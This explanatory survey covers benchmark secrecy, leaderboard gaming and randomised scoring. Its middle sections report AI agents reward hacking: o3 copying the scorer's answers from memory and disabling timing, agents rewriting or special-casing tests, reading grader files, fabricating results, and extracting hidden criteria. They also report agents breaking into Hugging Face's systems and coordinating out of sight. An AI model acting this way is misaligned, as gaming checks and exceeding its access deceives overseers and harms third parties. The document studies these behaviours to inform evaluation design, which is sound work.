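*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the second version of the benchmark splits the hidden tasks into a semi-private set of 120 for the leaderboard during a competition and a fully private set of another 120 for the final scores. The 2024 report had claimed that such a split eliminates the risk of overfitting to the private set. That is true only as long as the organisers don't return final scores on the same tasks year after year. To test a commercial model, the organisers also have to send the semi-private tasks to the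 company that runs it, which they acknowledge carries some risk of leakage.

Keeping the original tasks secret also did not improve their quality. The best entry of 2020 solved 20% of them, but all the teams together solved 49%, and every team used some form of brute-force search. The organisers concluded that a large part of the test provided little information about general intelligence.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

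Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed questions. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a rating. Since the questions are always new, nobody can memorise them, but developers can still enter several versions of a model and publish the best.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could do this on a large scale. They collected a sample of battles from January to March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10. Companies did not have to publish their private test results. Singh and colleagues found no academic lab that had tested privately.

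The researchers could not see the private scores, so they simulated the effect of choosing the best variant. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from twenty in their description of the simulation. These figures can't both be right for the same setup, since twenty variants should produce a larger gain than ten.

A live experiment better shows how much luck contributes. Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard deviation due to luck is roughly 11 points, so the best of ten identical entries would gain about 17 points by chance and the best of 27 about 22. Most of a gain of 50 or 100 points would have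 to come from real differences between the variants.

Real differences between versions can be large. When the researchers entered two release candidates of a bigger model, Aya-Vision-32B, they were rated 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The company would have been right to think that Arena's voters preferred the higher-rated version, although luck probably accounted for some of the 38 points. The ratings don't show whether that version was better at anything else. Each of these comparisons had only two entries, because the researchers wanted to avoid using up too many volunteers' votes.

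Private tests have legitimate uses, as Singh and colleagues accept, since developers need to try out unfinished models without revealing them. The inflation due to luck should fade if Arena bases a model's rating on votes cast after its release. But a company with 27 tries can still find the version that suits Arena's voters best, and further votes don't remove that advantage over a company that has to guess with its only try.

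The same companies also saw more of the questions. Arena sends each prompt to the developers whose models will answer it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The researchers then trained models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from 0 to 70% raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark whose prompts come from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

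Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. In November 2024 they asked Arena's organisers why some models appeared in far fewer battles than others. The organisers published a policy the following month that promised consistent sampling, but Singh and colleagues still saw disparities in 2025. They recommend that Arena allow each company perhaps three variants at a time and publish every score, including those of private variants, which would let readers correct for the number of tries.

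### A simulated market of developers

Nobody can run the same industry twice to see what developers would do if all benchmarks became private, so *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation. It has six simulated AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Language models play the developers, regulators and investors in some runs, and fixed rules replace them in others.

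Each simulated developer has a level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, plus some noise. Customers care about a different weighted average of the same abilities. Dave and colleagues measure the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to what it tests.

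With language models as players, this gap narrowed on ten benchmarks and widened on three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning) when all the benchmarks went from public to private. With players that followed fixed rules, it narrowed on nine and widened on four.

The explanation lies mainly in how the abilities are weighted, not in secrecy itself. In the simulation, a private benchmark weights the six abilities slightly differently from its public version. This difference stands in for effects such as memorised questions and practice on the format. Suppose a developer has 50 points in knowledge and 70 in reasoning. A clinical benchmark that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35 gives a score of 57. If the private version weights them equally, the score is 60, although the developer's model is no more useful to doctors than before. On most of the benchmarks,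 the change in weights did the opposite and gave more credit to abilities that the developers had neglected.

Dave and colleagues also ran a version in which the private benchmarks had the same weights as the public ones. The pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of the runs, roughly what chance would produce.

The simulation is useful mainly as a warning to designers. A hidden test that measures something slightly different from its public description can end up further from what customers need, and its designers may not notice. The number of benchmarks whose gaps narrowed or widened means little outside the simulation, because it depends on weights that the researchers chose by hand. When they started the simulation with a different set of benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules. They call the simulation a source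 of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market.

### What private tests cost

If nobody else can see the questions, everyone has to trust the people who wrote them. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards, also sells training data, and that OpenAI and Cohere were its customers while it evaluated their models. A company in this position has an incentive to write tests that suit its clients. Even without bad intent, people who write both the training data and the test may prefer answers in their own style.

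Bansal and Maini simulated this second problem with two AI models in place of two companies' expert annotators. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies on about 800 new prompts. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude chose its own copy 60.9% of the time. The copy trained on the judge's answers led by 7 rating points when GPT-4o judged and by 81 when Claude did.

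The judges clearly disagree, but the experiment can't show how much of the bias belongs to each. If Claude's copy really was better on 61% of the prompts, only GPT-4o was biased, but if the copies were equally good, nearly all the bias was Claude's. Only a neutral judge could settle this, and outsiders can't use their own judge when the test is private.

Outsiders can't look for mistakes in hidden questions either. Cruz and Aji mention that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K problems. Vendrow and colleagues then published a cleaned version of the test, on which Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. They could clean it because the problems were public. If the test had been private, the two models might have stayed tied until the operator found the mistakes.

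One partial solution is to publish half of the questions. Readers can then see what the test is like, and a model that does much better on the public half than on the private half has probably learned the public questions. This comparison works only if the halves are equally hard. On the first version of the ARC benchmark, the public tasks were generally easier than the private ones, so a model could do worse on the private tasks without having overfitted.

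Secrecy also affects developers unequally. An organiser can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so its developer never sees the questions. A commercial model usually runs on the company's servers, so the company receives every question. It may promise not to store them, but the organiser can't check. Sculley and colleagues therefore suggest treating a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to such a model. By this standard, most private benchmarks that cover commercial models already count as leaked. The rule seems too strict as a description of what companies do with the questions, but it is sensible for deciding how long to rely on a test.

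### A sealed exam

If a test starts to leak the first time it is used, one solution is to use it only once. Cruz and Aji propose an exam for language models like the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers first publish the rules, including the time limits, permitted tools and scoring method. They then collect problems from outside contributors, who may not enter their own models, and seal the collection. They publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file so that they can later prove they haven't altered it.

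Developers submit a finished model before they learn anything about the problems, including the types of tasks. The organisers run all the models under the same conditions and publish the scores. Afterwards they release the problems and the scoring code so anyone can check the results.

This addresses both ways scores go wrong. Developers get no score until their model is final, so they can't adjust it to the hidden problems. Each developer enters only one model, so nobody can pick the luckiest of 27 results. Developers can still use other tests to choose among their variants, but that choice doesn't exploit luck on the exam.

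Nobody has tried the full proposal, but several contests have used parts of it. In a Kaggle contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored them months later against newly published findings. The Konwinski Prize freezes the submitted models for three months, then tests them on software problems that people reported in the meantime. In both cases the answers did not exist when developers finished their work, which protects the test better than any promise to keep the answers secret.

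The scheme is weakest for commercial models. A company could change the model behind its servers during the exam or quietly add other tools, and Cruz and Aji admit that a promise to keep the version fixed does not technically prevent this. They want separate rankings for models that the organisers run themselves. The scheme also still requires some trust, though less than before, because somebody has to keep the problems secret until the exam.

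The exam would also take a lot of work for the information it provides. Every round needs new problems, which makes it hard to compare models from different years, and Cruz and Aji expect that recruiting enough good question writers may be difficult. A small set of tasks could favour whichever abilities the organisers happened to include. An exam of 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, like any other test of that length, and anyone who doubts a surprising result would have to write another 100 questions to check it.

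## AI systems that can see how they are scored

A sealed exam stops developers from adjusting a model to the test, but the model can still adjust its own work while it takes the test. This matters most for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. An agent can often run the tests, read the grading script or come across files that the organisers left behind. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents gamed their scores even though their weights stayed the same and nobody trained them on the results. By the argument for observing without optimising, those scores should have stayed valid.

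### Feedback without training

In 2024, Pan, Jones and colleagues described how feedback loops can cause what they called in-context reward hacking in language models. A model's context window holds the text it can use at one time, including its instructions, its earlier attempts and any scores it has received. New text there can change what the model does next without changing its weights.

Suppose an agent writes subject lines for a shop's newsletter and sees what share of customers opened each one. Lines that hint at a problem with an order are opened more often, so the agent writes more of them. The open rate rises while customers get increasingly annoyed. If the shop deletes the history of subject lines and open rates, the next subject line will probably be as harmless as the first.

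This is the same loop as an engineer's repeated adjustments, but the agent goes through it alone, within one task. (A program that edits prompts to please a judge does something similar, but its edits carry over to later tasks.)

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for any case in which a model games a score while it works, including when it reads the tests and writes code to satisfy them.

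### o3 and the scoring function

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on tests of software development and AI research. One task asked for a fast program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring system had already worked out and returned it without computing anything. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure running time. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on these tests.

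o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. That made the function easier to bypass and may also have drawn the model's attention to the possibility.

But METR also offers two other explanations. RE-Bench tasks are harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and passes it the results). METR also searched for cheating differently. On HCAST, it had another AI model flag suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores and then read every run of the three task families where it had found cheating, which turned up many more cases. So the true ratio may be smaller than 43, and the comparison can't show how much of it comes from seeing the scoring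 function.

METR also tested whether instructions would reduce cheating. It ran o3 20 times with each of five prompts on one RE-Bench task and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
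|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The code will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 70% and 80% is only two runs, so none of these additions clearly helped. o3 also did not seem to misunderstand the task. After one such plan, METR asked the model ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. The people who had tried the same tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them.

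### Hiding the tests

Zhong and colleagues gave agents the same tasks with different access to the tests, which separated the effect of access from the difficulty of the task. They took programming problems from two established benchmarks and altered the tests so that no correct solution could pass. For example, a function for recognising prime numbers might have to reject 7 to pass. They told the agents to follow the written specification and not to change the tests. Any agent that passed had therefore violated the specification.

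The researchers made 349 such tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software. When one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of them. When the researchers instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and o3 on 49%. Agents cheated much less on short, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% when one expected value was wrong.

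In these runs, agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored their honest performance and stopped them from rewriting tests. This helped a great deal with Claude Opus 4.1, since Claude models did more than 79% of their cheating by rewriting tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods and could still cheat in ways that only require reading a test, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the value it expected, or redefining "equal" so that every comparison succeeded.

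The result for hidden tests partly follows from the design, because an agent can hardly pass a test that requires a wrong answer without knowing which one. Zhong and colleagues measured how often cheating succeeded, so hidden tests may have left the agents just as willing to cheat but without the means. That is enough for a valid score, but it is less reassuring about how the agent will behave elsewhere.

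Feedback had a smaller effect. Averaged over all the models, letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests failed raised the share of solvable SWE-bench problems they solved from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating on the contradictory version from 33% to 38%.

Instructions sometimes worked much better than in METR's test. On contradictory LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if a test was flawed. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Strict instructions helped less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. When agents could also end the task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9% and o3's to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

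METR's prompts told o3 what not to do, whereas these prompts gave the agent another way to finish. This probably explains part of the contrast, although the tasks also differed.

### Shortcuts that agents can ignore

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks that they could solve honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. An impossible task, by contrast, leaves an agent no honest way to pass. The system prompt didn't mention evaluation. Thaman classified the agents' logged actions with fixed rules and recorded separately whether the final answer was correct.

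One task was to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 instead listed the contents of the folder, found an index that the grader used, and copied the answers in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work. The script only checked that a report contained three numbers and that a model file existed, so the agent invented the numbers and submitted an empty model file.

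Each task also had a harder variant with more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but the same shortcuts. The table lists the share of runs with an exploit for eight of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
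| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models could be chance, but none of the 13 models cheated less on the harder variants. Thaman concludes that agents take shortcuts when honest work becomes too laborious by comparison. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which seems to contradict this. However, the impossible versions had no honest solution at any level of difficulty, and the easier ones may have left agents more time to find a dishonest one.

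Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by restricting file access, protecting the grading files, checking each step and randomising intermediate outputs. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, and the agents' success rate stayed almost the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Restricting file access alone cut the exploit rate by 37%. An honest agent doesn't need the grader's index. By contrast, hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench had lowered honest performance, probably because programmers use tests to find out what a program should do.

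Another of Thaman's results complicates the case for hiding grading criteria from agents. When agents had to complete several steps in a row, exploits rose slowly up to four steps, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against criteria the agent can't access, for example by running a trained model on hidden data. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts once they can no longer check their own work. If so, hiding a criterion would protect the score based on it but encourage cheating on the steps leading up to it. The levelling off is some evidence that length alone doesn't cause the jump. But the hidden check comes fifth in all four task families, so the experiment can't rule out other features of that step as the cause.

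### A visible score and a hidden one

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents a public score to improve and withheld a second set of data from them. The agents built prediction models for artificial data tables, scored them with a read-only program as often as they liked, and kept the changes that helped.

Each of the three tasks contained a planted shortcut. In the first, many rows came from the same source, such as a single user, so the agent could look up the source's average instead of making a prediction. In the second, the training data contained near-copies of the test rows. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so no legitimate method could do better than 50% on average. All three shortcuts raised the public score but did not help on the hidden data.

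Two AI judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was highest for Claude Opus 4.6 (76.1%) and lowest for Kimi K2.5 (20.8%), but Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. The rate was much lower on the coin-flip task (16.3%) than on the other two (82.5% and 72.5%).

These figures include more than deliberate cheating. The agents' instructions were simply to get the best public score. Looking up a source's average uses only the training data, which the rules allowed. The judges were instructed to count even ordinary optimisation as hacking if the result failed on the hidden data, so an agent could meet this definition by doing what the user had asked.

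Half of the runs avoid most of this problem because their prompt explicitly warned against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping sources. The judges still found hacking in 54.0% of these runs, compared with 60.2% of those without the warning. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference. Its rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% with the warning, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

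In the runs that both judges classified as hacking, six of the seven agents named or questioned the shortcut at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed doubt that its method was valid in about a third of such runs, then submitted the result anyway.

BAITBENCH comes closest to the situation described in the argument for observing without optimising. Nobody updated the agents' weights, and the agents couldn't change how the score worked. Repeatedly reading the public score was enough to stop it tracking performance on new data. But the prompt made the score a goal, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do with a score they aren't asked to raise. It also used a single score per task, so it doesn't test whether agents would seek out whichever component of a composite is easiest to raise.

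### Earlier training as an explanation

An agent gets no reward for a high score on a test that isn't part of its training, so it isn't obvious why it would pursue one. METR's explanation is that o3 learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, where cheating was rewarded, and that the behavior carried over to tests that resemble the training tasks.

Anthropic gave a similar account of its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the model's system card, a published report on its abilities and risks. The model sometimes wrote code that worked only for particular tests, and Anthropic attributed this at least partly to training that had rewarded such code. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, cite this case and ask whether reinforcement learning has the same effect in general.

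Researchers built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. Five of them involve no coding. In one coding setting, the model must summarise articles, but one file is empty, and the grading script only checks that every answer exists and has the right format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the script and made up a summary of the missing article. In a customer service setting, the model tells customers where they can rate it, and the researchers measure whether it withholds the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones.

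The researchers compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. (A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%.) Across pairs, the average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. This fits METR's explanation, because all of these models had trained on mathematics and coding problems.

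Thaman found a similar pattern in two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which then learned mainly from examples of good answers, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. But R1-Zero also lacked V3's training on examples, which may explain some of the difference.

Other explanations are plausible. Some of the earlier models in the four pairs struggled with the more complicated settings and may not have got far enough to cheat. More capable models may also just be better at finding loopholes, although Rogero describes the evidence on capability as mixed. Zhong and colleagues generally saw more cheating from stronger models, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, and on a benchmark called SpecBench, more capable models cheated less overall. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues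 also can't tell whether the later models were repeating exploits that training had rewarded or had learned a general way of reasoning that makes exploits more likely.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to high rates. According to Thaman, the Claude 4.5 models had the lowest rates on the benchmark, and their training combined reinforcement learning with other methods meant to make them safe and helpful.

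If METR is right, a defender of the argument for observing without optimising could reply that its first premise still holds, because pressure did spoil these scores, though it came from earlier training on other scores. But leaving a metric out of training would then not reliably protect it from gaming, because training on similar metrics has taught the model to look for ways to raise any score it can see.

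### When the treatment of cheating decides the score

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run on the same scaffolding (METR, 2026). METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks and normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on that rule.

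| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the runs out removed the data for several of the longest tasks. R&D World reports that the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

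More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this. When a model cheats on a task, METR learns nothing about whether the model could have solved it honestly. Counting the run as a failure underrates a model that could have, and counting it as a success overrates one that couldn't. (OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication.)

A shortcut that raises a component score also raises the composite. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. In the five cases where they could compare scores for the same task with and without a shortcut, the difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. A gain of that size on every task in a component weighted at 10% would add 4.5 to 10 points to a 100-point composite.

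The smallest of these differences came from Frontier Science, a set of research problems. Shao and colleagues found that the agent had gained credit through a shortcut in 67% of the successful runs they audited there, usually by finding the paper behind the question and copying its solution. The real share may be higher, because the AI judge used in the audit missed about a quarter of the copied solutions in a hand-labelled sample. The largest difference came from a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission. Several other benchmarks had few problems or none.

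### Graders that agents haven't seen

Hiding the scoring rule is less effective when agents look for it, as they did in several cases from 2026 that Rogero describes. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, in some cases by trying to extract the grading criteria from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out from the question which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the encrypted answers online. Anthropic found two runs in which this succeeded and sixteen in which it failed.

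The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them had been messaging each other through an unsanctioned message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

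Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in a post. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scorer worked. If so, keeping the scoring method secret gave the agents a reason to attack instead of discouraging them.

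The investigators had to infer this motive from records of what the agents did and wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined had been falsified. The incident is also only weak evidence that agents pursue scores without any history of reward. Rogero notes that OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal system for more than two months while their training continued, which may have reinforced this kind of behaviour.

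The agents in all of these cases searched for information about the grader, but an agent can also infer how a grader works from the task itself. Shao and colleagues built a test in which an agent had to work out which variables caused which others. The program that generated the data happened to list causes before their effects. A method that relied on this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639 without solving the intended problem. The submitted code looked normal, and only someone who knew how the data had been generated could see the shortcut.

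Evidence about what models believe while being tested is harder to interpret. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for remarks in which a model suspected that it was being tested, and found very few. The true number could be higher, since most developers reveal little of their models' reasoning. The researchers also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that when Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to suppress such suspicions, the model misbehaved more often in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it. This suggests that believing it is observed affects a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model was working out how it would be scored.

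Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied this more directly. According to Rogero's summary, they trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and about what a grading program would reward, then gave it tasks on which the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what it believed the grader would reward, and versions from later in its training did so more. Because the researchers supplied these beliefs, the study shows how o3 acts on a belief about its grader, but not how often it would form such a belief, or a correct one, on its own.

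## Randomising which components count

An agent that finds the scoring rule can see which component is easiest to raise. If the organisers wait until the work is finished to choose at random which components count, the agent will still know which is easiest, but not whether it will count. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses this kind of randomisation along with three other defences against gaming: secrecy, diversification and deciding the details afterwards.

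### Four defences and their costs

People can't game a metric they don't know. If they understand the goal, they will still work towards whatever they expect the metric to cover, but otherwise they have nothing to aim at. People can also eventually infer the metric from who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore considers a secret metric most useful if the organisers use it once and then replace it, as schools do with exam questions.

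Diversification means adding measures. A school system that scores only reading and arithmetic gives science and art a weight of zero, so adding even a crude measure of arts teaching makes schools less likely to cut that teaching. But the designers have to work out how people could game each new measure, and more tests don't help if students cheat on all of them in the same way.

Evaluators can also choose the measures or weights after seeing the results, which lets them ignore a measure that somebody has gamed. But participants then get their feedback late, and they may suspect the evaluators of favouritism. Manheim suggests either limiting evaluators to dropping or reweighting parts of a composite announced in advance, or having an uninvolved third party decide.

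Randomisation removes that suspicion if the organisers commit to the procedure beforehand. But random weights fit the true goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and participants may think it unfair that chance affects their reward.

Manheim also argues that uncertain weights make gaming less rewarding on average, but uncertainty alone doesn't have this effect. If clarity always has a weight of 0.3, a 40-point gain in clarity adds 12 points to the composite. If the weight is instead 0.6 half of the time and zero otherwise, the same gain still adds 12 points on average. Someone who cares only about the average therefore has no reason to behave differently unless randomisation has some other effect.

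### A worker who hedges

Economists have found a reason to randomise in people's dislike of risk. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't predict what the examination would cover. A modern example of gaming a known formula is the U.S. News law school ranking, which at the time used a published weighted average of four groups of indicators. Some schools cut full-time places to raise their students' median test score, and some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figures.

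In the model of Ederer and colleagues, an employer hires a worker for a job with two tasks and wants both of them done. One task costs the worker more effort than the other, and only the worker knows which. If e1 is the work done on the cheaper task and e2 the work done on the costlier one, the cost to the worker is

½ × (e1 + λ × e2)²

where λ is at least 1 and describes how much costlier the second task is. The employer sees a noisy measure of each task and pays according to a weighted sum of the two, so the worker's pay is in effect a composite score.

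If both tasks have the same published weight, the worker does only the easier one. The employer could correct this by paying λ times as much for the harder task, but doesn't know which task the worker finds harder. Letting the worker choose between two contracts doesn't help, because the worker is tempted to take the one that pays more for the task they find easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts gets both kinds of worker to work on both tasks.

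Now suppose the employer announces that a coin toss will decide which task counts, and the worker must choose how much to do on each before learning the result. A worker who neglects the more demanding task will be well paid on one outcome and badly paid on the other. A risk-averse worker values an extra pound more when pay is low, which is when more work on the neglected task would have raised it.

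The worker therefore moves effort towards the costlier task until an extra pound in the bad case is worth λ times as much as one in the good case. Ederer and colleagues assume that the value of an extra pound falls exponentially as pay rises, at a rate r that measures risk aversion. If each unit of work on the task that counts pays β, the ratio between the two values is exp(r × β × (e1 − e2)). Setting this equal to λ gives

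e1 − e2 = log λ / (r × β)

as long as the worker does some work on both tasks. The gap shrinks if the worker dislikes risk more, if more money is at stake, or if the tasks are closer in cost.

Suppose λ is 1.5, β is 10 and the measurements are exact. The employer values balance, so the work is worth 10 × (3 × the smaller amount + the larger amount) / 4. The employer's payments have to compensate the worker for both the effort and the gamble.

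| Risk aversion r | Work on cheaper task | Work on costlier task | Value of the work | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 14.8 | 8.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 15.4 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 7.2 |

By the formulas of Ederer and colleagues, the best published contract would leave the employer 3.3 here, so the coin toss is worthwhile from the third row down. In the first two rows, lowering β would leave the employer with more, but not more than 3.3. Once the worker does both tasks, the coin toss costs the employer less if the worker is more risk-averse, because a more cautious worker splits effort more evenly between the tasks, which makes pay depend less on the toss.

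### When a published rule is better

Ederer and colleagues also prove that a published contract is better if the employer knows which task is easier for the worker, or if the tasks are equally hard. It is also better if the worker doesn't mind risk enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer values balance too little to justify the harder work.

Randomising also makes the worker's pay more sensitive to measurement error. When both tasks count equally, the errors in the two measures partly cancel out, but when only one counts, its whole error affects the pay. The employer can compromise by giving the less favoured task a smaller weight instead of none, but this weight must be less than 1/λ of the larger one. If λ is 1.5, tossing a coin to decide which task gets a weight of 0.55 and which gets 0.45 would achieve nothing, because the worker would still do only the task they find easier.

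In three extreme cases, randomisation lets the employer do almost as well as if they knew which task the worker found easier. This happens when the tasks are almost equally hard for the worker, when the worker is very cautious and the measures are accurate, or when the two measures' errors are so similar that averaging wouldn't remove them.

Ederer and colleagues extend their model to more than two tasks, where the employer rewards a random subset and each worker finds one task particularly hard. Suppose a composite has nine components, as the Intelligence Index does, and one of them takes a developer 1.5 times as much effort to raise as each of the others. By their formula, the developer will work on the harder component only if at most six components count in each draw.

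The employer could also choose which task to reward more highly after seeing the results, much like Manheim's evaluators who decide afterwards. A self-interested employer would choose the weights that cost less, so the worker would expect the heavier weight to fall on whichever task they had neglected. In an earlier version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues found that this balances the worker's effort between the tasks even better than a coin toss and leaves the employer at least as well off.

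The most important limitation is that Ederer and colleagues only allow pay that is a weighted sum once the coin has landed. They acknowledge that if the employer could use any formula, some published formula would provide the same incentives for less money, since it wouldn't have to compensate anyone for a gamble. In the coin-toss example with exact measurement, that formula is

−(1/r) × log[(exp(−r × β × e1) + exp(−r × β × e2)) / 2]

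which is a smoothed version of the minimum. It rises mostly with the weaker task, so a worker gains little by piling up more of the stronger one.

Ederer and colleagues prefer the coin toss because workers would find such a formula hard to understand. That is a good reason in a workplace but a weaker one in AI evaluation, where software can compute any formula and participants are used to mathematics. A designer who wants balanced components could therefore publish a rule that rewards balance, such as a minimum or a set of groups, instead of tossing a coin. The designer would still have to choose a rule that suits the true goal, which is the same problem as choosing the weights.

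### Dropping criteria during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried randomisation in AI training. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science prompts, whose rubrics had just under 30 criteria on average. At every training step, they drew a random part of each rubric and calculated the reward from that part alone:

reward = (c1·w1·s1 + ... + cK·wK·sK) / (c1·w1 + ... + cK·wK)

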